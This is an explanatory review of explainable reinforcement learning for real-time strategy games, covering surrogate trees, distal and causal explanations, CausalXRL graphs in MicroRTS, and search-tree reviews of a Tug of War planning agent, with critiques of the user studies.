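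The 97.4% is good evidence that the tree's rules usually lead to the same action as the agent's network. As with the equations, though, the figure is hard to judge without knowing how varied the agent's actions were. Some agents are very repetitive. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a single leaf of the surrogate tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always recommends the same switching action. *ReShap* (2026) recorded games by agents trained in two Atari games and found fewer than two distinct actions for one training algorithm. A rule that always named that action would match such an agent perfectly without explaining why the agent chose it.

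The errors, though few, may also matter a lot, because an agent that trains soldiers for minutes and then attacks once makes its most important decision in a tiny share of its moves. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate that matched its Ms. Pacman agent on 82.9% of actions but played much worse. Another surrogate, for Road Runner, matched its agent on only 54.7% of actions but slightly outperformed it.

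Even perfect agreement would not show that the tree and the network respond to the same things. If the number of barracks always rises with time, the tree might split on barracks while the network responds to time. The explanation would then be wrong, even though the two would agree in every ordinary match. They would differ in a match where the agent lost its barracks.

A tree with four leaves, one per action, can also hold only one set of conditions for each action. An agent might build supply depots early to make room for soldiers and later to block a ramp, but the tree has only one leaf for building depots. Larger trees avoid this problem but are harder to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 leaves per agent at a depth of 15. Small trees may still be useful as a basis for other explanations.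 *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes text based on a surrogate tree.

### The three scenarios

To test the explanations on people, Madumal and colleagues used the original StarCraft II task and built two new maps:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and an army and destroys the enemy. It has four actions.
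- In the rescue scenario, the agent uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it back, with an armed unit for protection. It has five actions.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control one side of a divided map. Together they have to put up a series of buildings that lead to an elite unit, which the participant then transports to a base. The agent has five actions and the participant four.

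The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk and kept the results of 90 after removing 16 who failed quality checks. On average, the participants rated their StarCraft II experience 1.47 out of 5.

Each participant saw all three scenarios, each under a different explanation condition. A participant might see the adversarial scenario without explanations, the rescue scenario with causal explanations and the collaborative scenario with distal explanations. Within each scenario, the study therefore compares three different groups of 30 people.

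In each scenario, participants watched four clips of about ten seconds, asked why and why-not questions, and rated the explanations. They then watched four new clips. In the adversarial and rescue scenarios, they predicted what the agent would do next. In the collaborative scenario, they said what they themselves would do next, and the right answer was the action that best supported the agent. They could choose among three actions or answer "I don't know".

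### What people got right

| Scenario | Distal | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60% | 53% | 38% |
| Rescue | 80% | 71% | 62% |
| Collaborative | 81% | 50% | 46% |

The paper gives the causal figure for the adversarial scenario as 53% in one place and 50% in another, but the published counts and test statistics both fit 53%.

People given distal explanations did best in every scenario, but their lead over people given causal explanations was large only in the collaborative one. In that scenario, they got an average of 3.3 out of four questions right, and the causal group got 2.0.

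The main statistical tests treated each group's 120 answers as independent, although each person gave four related answers. The longer version of the paper adds t-tests on each participant's total score, which avoid this problem.

| Comparison | Scenario | p-value, separate answers | p-value, participants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal and causal | Adversarial | 0.297 | 0.325 |
| Distal and causal | Rescue | 0.095 | 0.221 |
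| Distal and causal | Collaborative | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Distal and no explanation | Adversarial | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Distal and no explanation | Rescue | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Distal and no explanation | Collaborative | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The large advantage in the collaborative scenario still holds, as does the advantage over no explanation in all three scenarios. The rescue result is the weakest, because it would miss the usual significance threshold after a strict correction for the study's nine comparisons.

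The p-values from the t-tests are consistent with a paired test, which compares matched scores, although the groups within each scenario consisted of different people. Pairing scores arbitrarily makes the test slightly less sensitive but does not create false differences.

### Satisfaction

Madumal and colleagues compared how often people gave distal and causal explanations the highest rating, 5 out of 5.

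| Item | Adversarial (distal / causal) | Rescue (distal / causal) | Collaborative (distal / causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56% / 45% | 33% / 35% | 40% / 20% |
| Sufficient detail | 56% / 40% | 35% / 34% | 41% / 18% |
| Satisfying | 46% / 40% | 29% / 36% | 42% / 23% |
| Understanding | 46% / 39% | 35% / 37% | 42% / 19% |

In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received the top rating about twice as often, and all four differences were significant (p ≤ 0.001). In the other two scenarios, the only significant difference was for sufficient detail in the adversarial scenario (p = 0.014).

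These tests again treat four ratings from one person as independent, and Madumal and colleagues report no t-tests for the ratings. People who like one explanation tend to like the next, so the problem may well be worse here. If everyone gave the same rating four times, the 120 ratings in a group would contain only as much information as 30, and the p-value for completeness in the collaborative scenario would rise to about 0.09. The correct p-value is probably between that and the one calculated by treating all 120 ratings as independent. Counting only the top rating also ignores whether the other participants chose a 4 or a 1.

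### Why the gain appeared where people had to act

Madumal and colleagues don't explain why distal explanations helped so much more in the collaborative scenario. One plausible reason is that a partner needs to know what the agent is preparing. A partner who hears which action a new building enables can prepare for that action, while hearing only that the building helps reach the final goal doesn't tell them what to contribute. Knowing the goal and the general order of events may be enough for someone who only has to predict the agent's next move.

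The other scenarios may also have left less room for improvement, though this fits the rescue scenario better than the adversarial one. Madumal and colleagues point out that participants could use common sense about rescues and battles. Without explanations, participants got 62% right in the rescue scenario but only 38% in the adversarial scenario, where distal explanations beat causal ones by just seven points.

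The collaborative task also required players to construct buildings in a particular order. Participants can learn that order from an explanation that names what each building makes possible, and then choose well without knowing anything about the agent. The gain may therefore come from a better explanation of the game, even though the researchers set out to explain the agent's policy.

The experiment cannot show which part of the distal answers helped, because they contained both thresholds from the tree and a later action, while the causal answers contained neither. Testing a version with thresholds but no later action would separate the two. It would also help to ask people for the agent's sub-goal, meaning what it is trying to achieve over its next handful of actions. Gyevnar and Towers suggest this question, though they acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition. It would be a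 more direct test of what a distal explanation is supposed to convey than asking for the next action.

In some later experiments, people also did better with explanations that covered more of the agent's future behaviour. In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, people identified the agent's goal 53.0% of the time when they saw a video of its play from a similar situation in training, compared with 22.5%, slightly below chance, when they saw a saliency map for the next action. However, videos and maps also differ in other ways. When people saw a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, they identified the goal only 34.9% of the time, and the figure was that high mostly because they recognized the one goal with negative rewards.

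Results for teamwork are mixed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, had people cook with a trained agent in the game Overcooked while arrows on the screen showed the agent's predicted next moves. The arrows improved the teams' performance and people's awareness of the situation. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used the same game with 38 participants but told them the agent's current subtask, such as fetching an onion, and found no significant effect on performance. The contrast fits the idea that partners benefit most from knowing what the agent will do next, but 38 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from knowing its current subtask.

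## Causal graphs learned from recorded play: MicroRTS and eight expert players

Both of Madumal and colleagues' methods rely on a hand-drawn causal graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) used a program to find the graph's arrows from data. Their StarCraft II agent had 15 minutes to train as many soldiers as possible, and the program described the game with six variables: workers, soldiers, barracks, supply depots, money and time.

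The program tests each possible arrow once. To decide whether depots affect soldiers, for example, it checks whether the current number of depots helps to predict the next number of soldiers when all the other variables are known. A neural network then learns how much each arrow matters under each action, and the program drops the weak ones. This produces an action influence model without anyone having to draw it. In an artificial environment full of misleading correlations, the method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the network's weights alone.

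In StarCraft II, the learned graph showed that depots make barracks possible and leave room for more soldiers. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more income. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had rarely tried building extra workers, so its records contained too little evidence. A graph learned from play can therefore be wrong about the game where the agent has little experience. A developer might find such a gap informative, but a novice could easily mistake it for a fact about StarCraft.

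### Two objections to the earlier graphs

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) raises two objections to these methods. The first is that someone watching the match may learn nothing new from arrows that belong to actions, because in a game with many units, each type of unit can do only a few things. Attacking units, for example, can only attack, so an arrow from them to the enemy base will appear whenever they are destroying it.

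The second objection is that independence tests take too long. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with *n*^(k+2), where *n* is the number of variables and *k* is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. CausalXRL instead fits one model for each pair of variables, so the number of models grows with *n*². With 14 variables and *k* = 3, *n*^(k+2) is about 540,000 and *n*² is 196.

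This objection applies to general algorithms such as PC, which *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes. PC starts with a line between every two variables and removes lines by testing for independence, first given no other variable, then given one, then two, and so on. The method of Yu and colleagues tests each pair of possible cause and effect only once. With six variables and one action as possible causes, and the next values of the six variables as possible effects, it needs 42 tests, and this number also grows roughly with *n*².

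### MicroRTS

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate their method in MicroRTS, a small RTS game for research. Two players harvest resources, construct buildings and fight on a grid, usually 16 by 16 cells. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce three types of combat unit.

| Unit | Cost | Health | Damage per attack | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 | 1 | 1 | Adjacent cells |
| Light | 2 | 4 | 2 | Adjacent cells |
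| Heavy | 2 | 4 | 4 | Adjacent cells |
| Ranged | 2 | 1 | 1 | Up to 3 cells |

In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) describe an interface they built for training agents in MicroRTS. Their best agent trained in about 60 hours on a single machine with one graphics processor. They report that AlphaStar used 3,072 specialized processor cores and 50,400 ordinary ones for 44 days. MicroRTS is still hard to follow because the agent commands all its units at once. In one version, called Gridnet, the network issues an order for every cell of the map at each step, and the game ignores orders for cells where the agent has no unit.

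According to slides by Zhang and colleagues, the agent they explain is of this Gridnet type. It plays blue against CoacAI (red), which won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. Both sides see the whole map.

### From unit counts to arrows

CausalXRL borrows its method from the statistics of treatments and outcomes. A doctor might ask how a patient's blood pressure would differ with and without a drug. CausalXRL asks how the number of enemy Heavy units would change with more or fewer Ranged units on the agent's side. It works as follows:

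1. Experts choose features that a person can understand. In MicroRTS, each feature is a count, such as the number of enemy barracks.
2. The program replays recorded matches and stores the counts each time one of them changes.
3. For every ordered pair of features, it trains a model to predict how the second feature will change next. The model's inputs are the first feature, all the other features and the time since the match began.
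4. It asks the model for two predictions that differ only in the first feature, and subtracts one from the other.
5. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of its estimates of this difference are all above zero or all below zero.

Step 4 calculates the conditional average treatment effect:

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here *f* is the model's prediction and *x* is the set of features that stay the same. The program rescales the counts so that 0 means an average number of units and 1 means one standard deviation above average. If the model predicts a change of −0.3 enemy Heavy units when the agent has many Ranged units and +0.1 when it has an average number, the effect is −0.4.

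The models are Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). Each tree sorts game states by yes-or-no questions and gives a small number, and the prediction is the sum of these numbers across many trees. BART also produces many versions of this sum that fit the data about equally well, which gives a range of estimates. In the example above, the arrow would stay if the middle 95% of estimates ran from −0.6 to −0.2, and disappear if they ran from −0.9 to +0.1.

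The inputs include the time since the match started so that the program doesn't draw an arrow between two counts merely because both rise over time.

The program applies the 95% rule to many pairs of features, since 14 features allow 182 possible arrows. If 5% of the pairs with no real effect passed by chance, a graph could have as many as nine false arrows, although Zhang and colleagues call the rule conservative. The true rate may be lower, because BART pulls weak effects towards zero.

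The rule also removes correct arrows, so a missing arrow is poor evidence that two things are unrelated. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, their example graph lost five arrows, including the one from the agent's base to its workers and the one from enemy barracks to enemy Heavy units. Both are certainly correct, because under the game's rules only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavy units. The arrows probably disappeared because the number of bases hardly varies in the recordings, which therefore provide as little evidence as Yu and colleagues had about workers.

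### The global graph and the local graph

The global graph summarizes all the recorded matches. It contains every feature, and its arrows have no weights. For example, one arrow runs from the agent's barracks to its Light units because barracks produce Light units. The local graph describes a single moment. The program puts the current counts into the same trained models and keeps the arrows that pass the 95% rule in that situation. Each of these arrows has a weight that gives the direction and strength of the effect.

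In the main example, the agent's workers are building a barracks while the enemy is already producing a Heavy unit. The local graph has negative arrows from the agent's Ranged units (weight −0.88) and Heavy units (−0.55) to the enemy's Heavy units. Zhang and colleagues' wording could also refer to two arrows between the agent's own Ranged and Heavy units, but the reading given here better fits their conclusion that the chain from barracks to Ranged units to enemy Heavy units is a promising strategy. In the recorded match, the agent built a Ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy Heavy unit.

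The weights are more informative than the arrows. Any combat unit can destroy a Heavy unit, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to action influence models also applies to the two arrows. But the rules don't imply that Ranged units have the larger effect. A Heavy unit destroys another Heavy unit with one attack, while a Ranged unit needs four, though it can attack from a distance. The difference between −0.88 and −0.55 must come from how the two sides used these units in the recordings.

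The meaning of −0.88 is less clear. Taken literally, the published procedure implies that an above-average number of Ranged units would make the enemy lose almost one extra Heavy unit by the next recorded change. That seems too large an effect for a single step, so the weights are probably safer to use as relative strengths than as forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the alternative, in which the agent made more Heavy units, and one of these destroyed an enemy Heavy unit as well. They treat this as confirmation of the graph, but it is weak evidence because a player with more combat units will usually destroy something. A better check would be to simulate both options many times and compare the average losses with the weights.

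### Variables the graph leaves out

The estimates are causal only if no missing variable affects both the supposed cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues assume there is none because, they say, their features include all the relevant ones. This is doubtful in MicroRTS, because the agent's network receives 6,912 values (27 for each of 256 cells), including the position and health of every unit, but the graph is based on a small number of unit counts.

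Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, examine when recorded play supports causal claims. When a program learns from another player's records, ordinary statistical estimates are also estimates of causal effects if the program has access to everything that player based decisions on. Otherwise, they may not be. In one of their examples, an injured athlete shoots less often and is also less likely to score, so a coach who doesn't know about the injury could misjudge how much shooting helps.

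The same could happen in MicroRTS. The agent might tend to build Ranged units when the enemy's Heavy units are already damaged. The Heavy units would soon die anyway, but the program counts units and ignores their health, so it would attribute their deaths to the Ranged units. The player's money could cause a similar error, since a richer player can afford more of everything.

Changing one count and nothing else is also artificial. An additional Ranged unit costs two resources, occupies the barracks during production and has to stand somewhere on the map. Its effect depends on all of this, so "one more Ranged unit" can mean several different changes to the game.

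Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the features. Several experts watch recordings and propose features independently, discuss disagreements while looking at the same moment of play, and then vote. Each vote is weighted by the expert's confidence. If experts with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 accept a feature and one with 0.5 rejects it, the feature scores 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. This should catch omissions that a single researcher would miss, but the resulting graph, like a hand-drawn one, leaves out anything that no expert considers relevant. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on experts as a limitation, along with the difficulty of finding and displaying causes among hundreds of variables.

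They also state that the graph is a surrogate for the agent's behaviour and does not show its internal reasoning. Even calling it a surrogate for behaviour may be an overstatement, because many arrows describe the rules of the game or the habits of CoacAI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an arrow can combine many simultaneous actions by both sides. The same agent could produce a different graph against a different opponent.

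Like the distal explanations, the graph can't show what the agent built a unit for. Huang and colleagues rewarded their agent with 4 points for every combat unit it produced, so an agent trained this way might build Ranged units just to collect the points. The model of Yu and colleagues is more closely connected to the agent, because the agent practised on matches that the model simulated. But the agent's policy was still a separate network, which might use the variables differently from the model.

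### Predicting the agent's actions

To test whether local graphs match an agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes of play in each of four environments, including MicroRTS-Lite, a version of MicroRTS. The features were the original game variables and the agent's actions, not the expert-chosen counts. The program predicted each action from the variables with arrows pointing to it, and gave stronger arrows more influence. The baselines were a linear model and a decision tree, both using all the game variables.

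| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

In MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL made about 30% fewer errors than the decision tree, but the causal graph may not be the reason. CausalXRL predicts with BART, which adds up many trees, and such combinations often predict better than one tree. A BART model that used all the variables and no graph would have been a more informative baseline. Zhang and colleagues also tested only moments when the graph had at least one arrow pointing to the action, so the results don't cover situations where the graph offered no explanation.

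The second test measured how long each method took to construct a global graph, with PC and FCI as the comparisons. FCI is related to PC but, unlike PC, tolerates hidden common causes.

| Environment | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

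CausalXRL was much faster, but 21 seconds matters little when the graph is built only once, for an agent that may have trained for days. Some of the times are also puzzling. FCI finished before PC in every case, although *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* describes FCI as running tests like those of PC and then more. And if half a second covers the training of 182 BART models, each took less than 3 milliseconds, which is remarkably fast for a sum of many trees. The times may therefore reflect particular implementations or exclude some of the computation. FCI also drops the assumption that is most doubtful in MicroRTS, which could justify the extra seconds.

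### SHAP scores

In the expert study, Zhang and colleagues compared local graphs with SHAP, a common way to score how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, which divide the result of a joint effort among the participants.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates these values with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always creates the majority, because no party has one alone and any two do. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a value of 1/3, even the one with only 2 seats.

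SHAP treats the features of a situation as the parties. Suppose an agent builds a barracks with a probability of 0.30 on average and 0.70 in the current state. Knowing only the number of enemy barracks would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.50, and knowing only the agent's money would raise it to 0.40. If the number of enemy barracks is considered first, it adds 0.20 and money adds the remaining 0.20. If money is considered first, it adds 0.10 and the enemy barracks add 0.30. Averaged over both orders, the enemy barracks score 0.25 and money scores 0.15, which together make up the full difference of 0.40.

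These scores show which features influenced one output, but not how the features affect each other. A viewer could learn that enemy barracks mattered without learning that barracks lead to Heavy units. Viewers also need to know which output the scores explain. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning often mixed up the agent's behaviour, the results of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those results. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which of these their scores explain.

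### Eight experts

The participants were eight RTS players with more than seven years of experience each and an average of over 1,000 hours of play. They took part by video call and thought aloud while using the graphs. After an introduction to MicroRTS and causality, they watched a match, wrote down the causal relationships they noticed and compared their list with the global graph. One participant said that working out both sides' strategies would normally take a lot of time and observation.

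They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. The study used a crossover design, with every participant answering different questions under two conditions. In one, they had the local graph but could not look at earlier states of the match. In the other, they could look back and see SHAP scores but had no graph. The paper's appendix doesn't mention SHAP when describing the second condition, but one participant's comment comparing the graph with SHAP suggests that at least some people saw the scores.

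All eight answers were correct with the local graph, compared with four of eight without it. These totals imply that each person answered one question under each condition, so four people were right only with the graph and nobody was right only without it. If the graph made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory because they intended it to illustrate how experts use the graphs and because eight people are too few for a reliable statistical comparison.

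The questions also favoured the graph. One asked how the agent would respond to an enemy that was building Heavy units, with answers such as "build a barracks, then more Ranged units". A graph with a chain from barracks to Ranged units to enemy Heavy units nearly gives the answer. Another asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy had more Heavy units, which people could answer by following an arrow. Participants may have shown mainly that they could read the graph. However, they answered without access to earlier states, which participants in the other condition had.

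Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Global graph | Local graph |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the agents | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Was satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident the agents will act as explained | Not asked | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | Not asked | 4.00 |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | Not asked | 4.75 |

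These ratings are high, but there are no SHAP ratings to compare them with. The highest is for consistency with the agents' strategies, which participants could judge only from the matches and graphs they had seen. The last three statements measure trust in the explanations more than trust in the agent as a player or teammate.

One participant, E5, wanted the global graph to show whether each effect was positive or negative. E5 was also confused by a feedback loop in a local graph, where the agent's Ranged units had a negative effect on its Heavy units and vice versa. Each arrow connects the current number of one unit type to a later change in the other, so the two effects don't contradict each other. Both types cost resources and come from the same barracks, so making more of one leaves less for the other. E5 recognized this trade-off only after the experimenter explained it. In the global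 graph, the two arrows between these units were among the three that disappeared when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 95% to 99%.

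## Showing the agent's search tree and reviewing its decisions step by step

Researchers fit causal graphs and surrogate trees to records of an agent's play, so these models may not match how the agent itself works. The moves of an agent that plans ahead can be explained more directly. Before each move, the agent predicts what would follow from several options, and these predictions form a tree of possible futures. Anyone who can read the tree can follow the calculation that produced the move. The Oregon State University group behind the tank experiment built a planning agent for a small RTS game and tested whether people could find mistakes in its trees.

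### Tug of War

The group made the game, Tug of War, with the StarCraft II engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. A match lasts at most 40 rounds of 30 seconds. Before each round, both players decide at the same time what to buy, and each can add buildings in only one lane.

Players can buy three types of building, and each building produces one unit per round. A marine building costs 50 minerals, a baneling building 75 and an immortal building 200. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. Players can't steer their units, which march down the lane and attack whatever they meet. Each player receives 100 minerals per round and can buy up to three pylons, each of which adds 75 minerals to this income. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive, the player with the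 weakest base loses.

The agent therefore makes only one decision every 30 seconds. But *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of possible purchases ranges from tens to tens of thousands, depending on the player's budget.

### How the agent searches

The agent uses three learned functions. An action ranker estimates how good each purchase is. A transition model predicts the next round's state from the current state and both players' purchases. An evaluation function estimates the chance of winning from a given state.

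For each decision, the agent keeps the 20 highest-ranked purchases for itself and the 10 highest-ranked for the enemy, and predicts the state that would follow each of the 200 combinations. It then searches one more round from each of these states, with five purchases for itself and three for the enemy. This gives 3,000 predicted states one minute ahead, and the evaluation function rates each of them.

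The agent then works back to the present using the minimax rule. It assumes the enemy will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, and picks the purchase with the best worst case. The following tree uses invented numbers and covers one round, with two options for each player.

| Agent buys | Enemy buys | Predicted state one round later | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine building, top lane | Baneling building, top lane | Banelings have killed the agent's marines | 40% |
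| Marine building, top lane | Marine building, bottom lane | The agent's marines have reached the enemy's top base | 90% |
| Baneling building, top lane | Baneling building, top lane | Neither side has advanced | 55% |
| Baneling building, top lane | Marine building, bottom lane | Each side has damaged a base | 60% |

The marine building is worth 40% and the baneling building 55%, so the agent buys the baneling building. If both enemy replies were equally likely, the marine building would be the better choice, with an average of 65% against 57.5%.

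In the real game, the enemy can't see the agent's purchase before making its own. The enemy purchases in the tree are therefore worst cases, and a viewer who reads them as forecasts may mistake a cautious assumption for a wrong prediction. A predicted state is also hard to check against the replay unless both players made the purchases that lead to it in the tree.

### What the tree explains and what it leaves out

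Lam and colleagues call the tree a "sound certificate" of the decision because the agent chooses the purchase with the highest value in it. In that respect, the tree is more faithful than a surrogate model.

However, the tree doesn't explain the estimates at its ends, which come from a neural network. In the example, the whole decision depends on four percentages, and the tree doesn't show why the first is 40% rather than 60%. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, compare these estimates to axioms and the agent's choice to a theorem. The choice follows from the estimates, but a viewer has to take the estimates on trust.

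Later versions of the display split each estimate into eight probabilities, one for each way the game can end. A game ends with one of the four bases either destroyed or the weakest after round 40. Like reward bars, these probabilities show what the agent expects but not why. The tree also doesn't explain why the action ranker discarded thousands of other purchases, which may include the one a viewer wants to ask about.

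People can read the tree only because the group described the game to the agent in terms that people understand, such as base health, the number of buildings and the number of units in each part of a lane. Lam and colleagues warn that some planning agents search over states that a network has encoded in its own way. A person could not read the states in such an agent's tree.

### Faults that the developers found

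In Lam and colleagues' case study, three developers of the software and two designers of the agent looked for faults together for about four hours. They started with 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions were unhelpful, because the agent gave nearly all its options the same chance of winning. The team then concentrated on moments just before the estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and on moments when the estimates varied widely between options. They found several kinds of fault:

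- A damaged base regained health in the next predicted state, although bases can't heal.
- The enemy had two immortals in a lane but no building that could produce them.
- In two branches where neither player bought anything for the bottom lane, the predicted number of marines there differed.
- The agent's base had almost no health left, so the game should have been over, but the tree continued for another round and gave the agent some chance of winning.
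- Two nearly identical series of purchases led to similar states, but the agent expected to destroy the top base in one case and the bottom base in the other.

To spot these faults, people need to know the rules and notice inconsistencies, but they don't have to play better than the agent. Lam and colleagues believe the agent played better than most people with some experience of the game, so its moves would be harder for them to judge.

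The rules are also easy to turn into automatic checks. The team wrote a script that searched the trees from six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the games, the agent made this mistake at the decision just before it lost, and some of the predicted gains were more than 10%. The researchers suspect that the agent had too little practice with badly damaged bases, because it usually won by the end of its training. *Beyond Value* (2022) develops a more systematic method for testing the inferences of planning agents, again using Tug of War as the example.

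The script's results don't show that the mistakes caused the defeats. The team did not run it on games that the agent won, and many wrong predictions don't change the agent's choice. In the example above, the agent would still buy the baneling building if the 90% should have been 70%. But if the 40% should have been 60%, the error made the agent reject the better purchase. To see whether a fault changed the decision, a developer has to correct the number and recalculate the tree.

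### A review procedure from the army

The developers knew the agent well enough to decide which parts of its search trees to examine. To guide people without that knowledge, Mai and colleagues adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. In these reviews, a leader asks the group what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to improve. Medical teams and fire services have since adopted the method. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit from such reviews, although those studies examined people's reviews of human performance.

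In the version for AI, one person reviews an agent to judge whether and when to rely on it. The procedure has seven steps, and the person repeats steps 3 to 6 for each part of the game under review.

| Step | What happened in the first study |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | A researcher explained the game and the review. |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | The researcher explained what the agent was trying to achieve. |
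| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should happen in the next three rounds? |
| 4. Identify what happened | After watching the rounds: what actually happened? |
| 5. Examine why it happened | Why did the rounds go this way? The participant noted anything good, bad or interesting on a card, then saw the tree and explained why the agent had acted as it did. |
| 6. Formalize learning from the decision | Would you let the AI make these decisions for you? What would you change to improve them? Would you let it make this category of decisions for you? |
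| 7. Formalize learning overall | The participant answered a final questionnaire about the procedure and the tree. |

### Eleven students and a paper tree

Mai and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 students who knew RTS games but had never taken an AI class. Each student reviewed one 22-round game with a researcher, stopping every three rounds. The trees were on paper and showed the agent's four best purchases.

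Many students said the questions kept their thinking organized. Others found them repetitive, and one found them unhelpful because experience with RTS games already seemed enough to understand the agent. The questions also influenced what people talked about. When the researchers labeled the students' statements by type, 107 of the 750 labels (14%) were for reasons why something happened. In the commentary study, only 3% of explanations gave such reasons. People can evidently give reasons when asked, though many of these may have been guesses.

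All 11 students judged the agent's decisions and justified their judgement at least once, which the researchers count as a high level of understanding. But the procedure asks students to do this, and the study had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how people use a search tree than of how much the procedure helps.

Some students inferred more from the tree than it showed. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and another believed that it had followed a plan for the whole game. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the tree could not have shown such a plan. Students also disagreed about how much the tree should show. Seven were happy with its width, three wanted it wider, and one wanted it narrower. One wanted to see the worst options as well as the best.

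### The full tree compared with a list of options

In their second study, Dodge and colleagues varied the explanation but kept the review procedure the same. They randomly assigned 22 students to two groups. One group could explore an interactive tree with predicted enemy purchases and future states. The other saw only the current state and the agent's possible purchases, each with its estimated value. Both groups reviewed seven decisions from the same game.

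The researchers then looked for written answers that drew on the explanation. Only 50 of 132 answers clearly did.

| Type of statement | Options and values only | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation from the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **20** | **48** |

The kind of bug report also differed. All four reports from people without the full tree objected to the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent all its money. People with the full tree sometimes made this objection too, but because their display showed predictions, they also disputed specific ones, such as the number of marines in the next round.

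The results don't show that the full tree helped people find more real faults, because the researchers did not score whether the reports were correct and counted a statement as a bug report even if the person only found the explanation confusing. A larger display also gives people more to write about.

Of the 21 people whose screen recordings survived, ten only moved or enlarged the display and never opened another branch. The only explanation they saw was the set of branches that the designers had chosen to show at the start.

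Only 15 people rated their workload, so the evidence is weak. People with the full tree reported lower mental demand (a median of 11, compared with 14.5) but more frustration (9, compared with 3).

### The same tree with and without the procedure

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure itself. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours of RTS experience and no AI classes, and randomly assigned 33 to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched the same game, which the agent lost, and looked for problems in the same trees at two decision points, with 10 to 40 minutes for each.

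Both groups predicted the agent's purchase and described what it then did. The procedure group also explained why the agent had done it and what they would change. They had to search the tree one row at a time, finishing each row before starting another. For every problem, they wrote what was wrong, why, and what should change, and they could add a label. The other group searched the tree freely and only had to mark and describe each problem.

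The trees contained ten known faults. Participants earned up to one point for locating each fault and up to one for describing it. Recall is the share of the 20 available points a participant earned. Precision is the points earned divided by twice the number of reports the participant submitted.

| Average per person | With the procedure | Without the procedure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
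| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.046 |

People using the procedure earned credit equivalent to fully identifying 2.3 of the ten faults, compared with 0.8 for the others. This large improvement held for both wrong predictions of future states and wrong estimates of who would win. People using the procedure still missed more than three-quarters of what they could have found.

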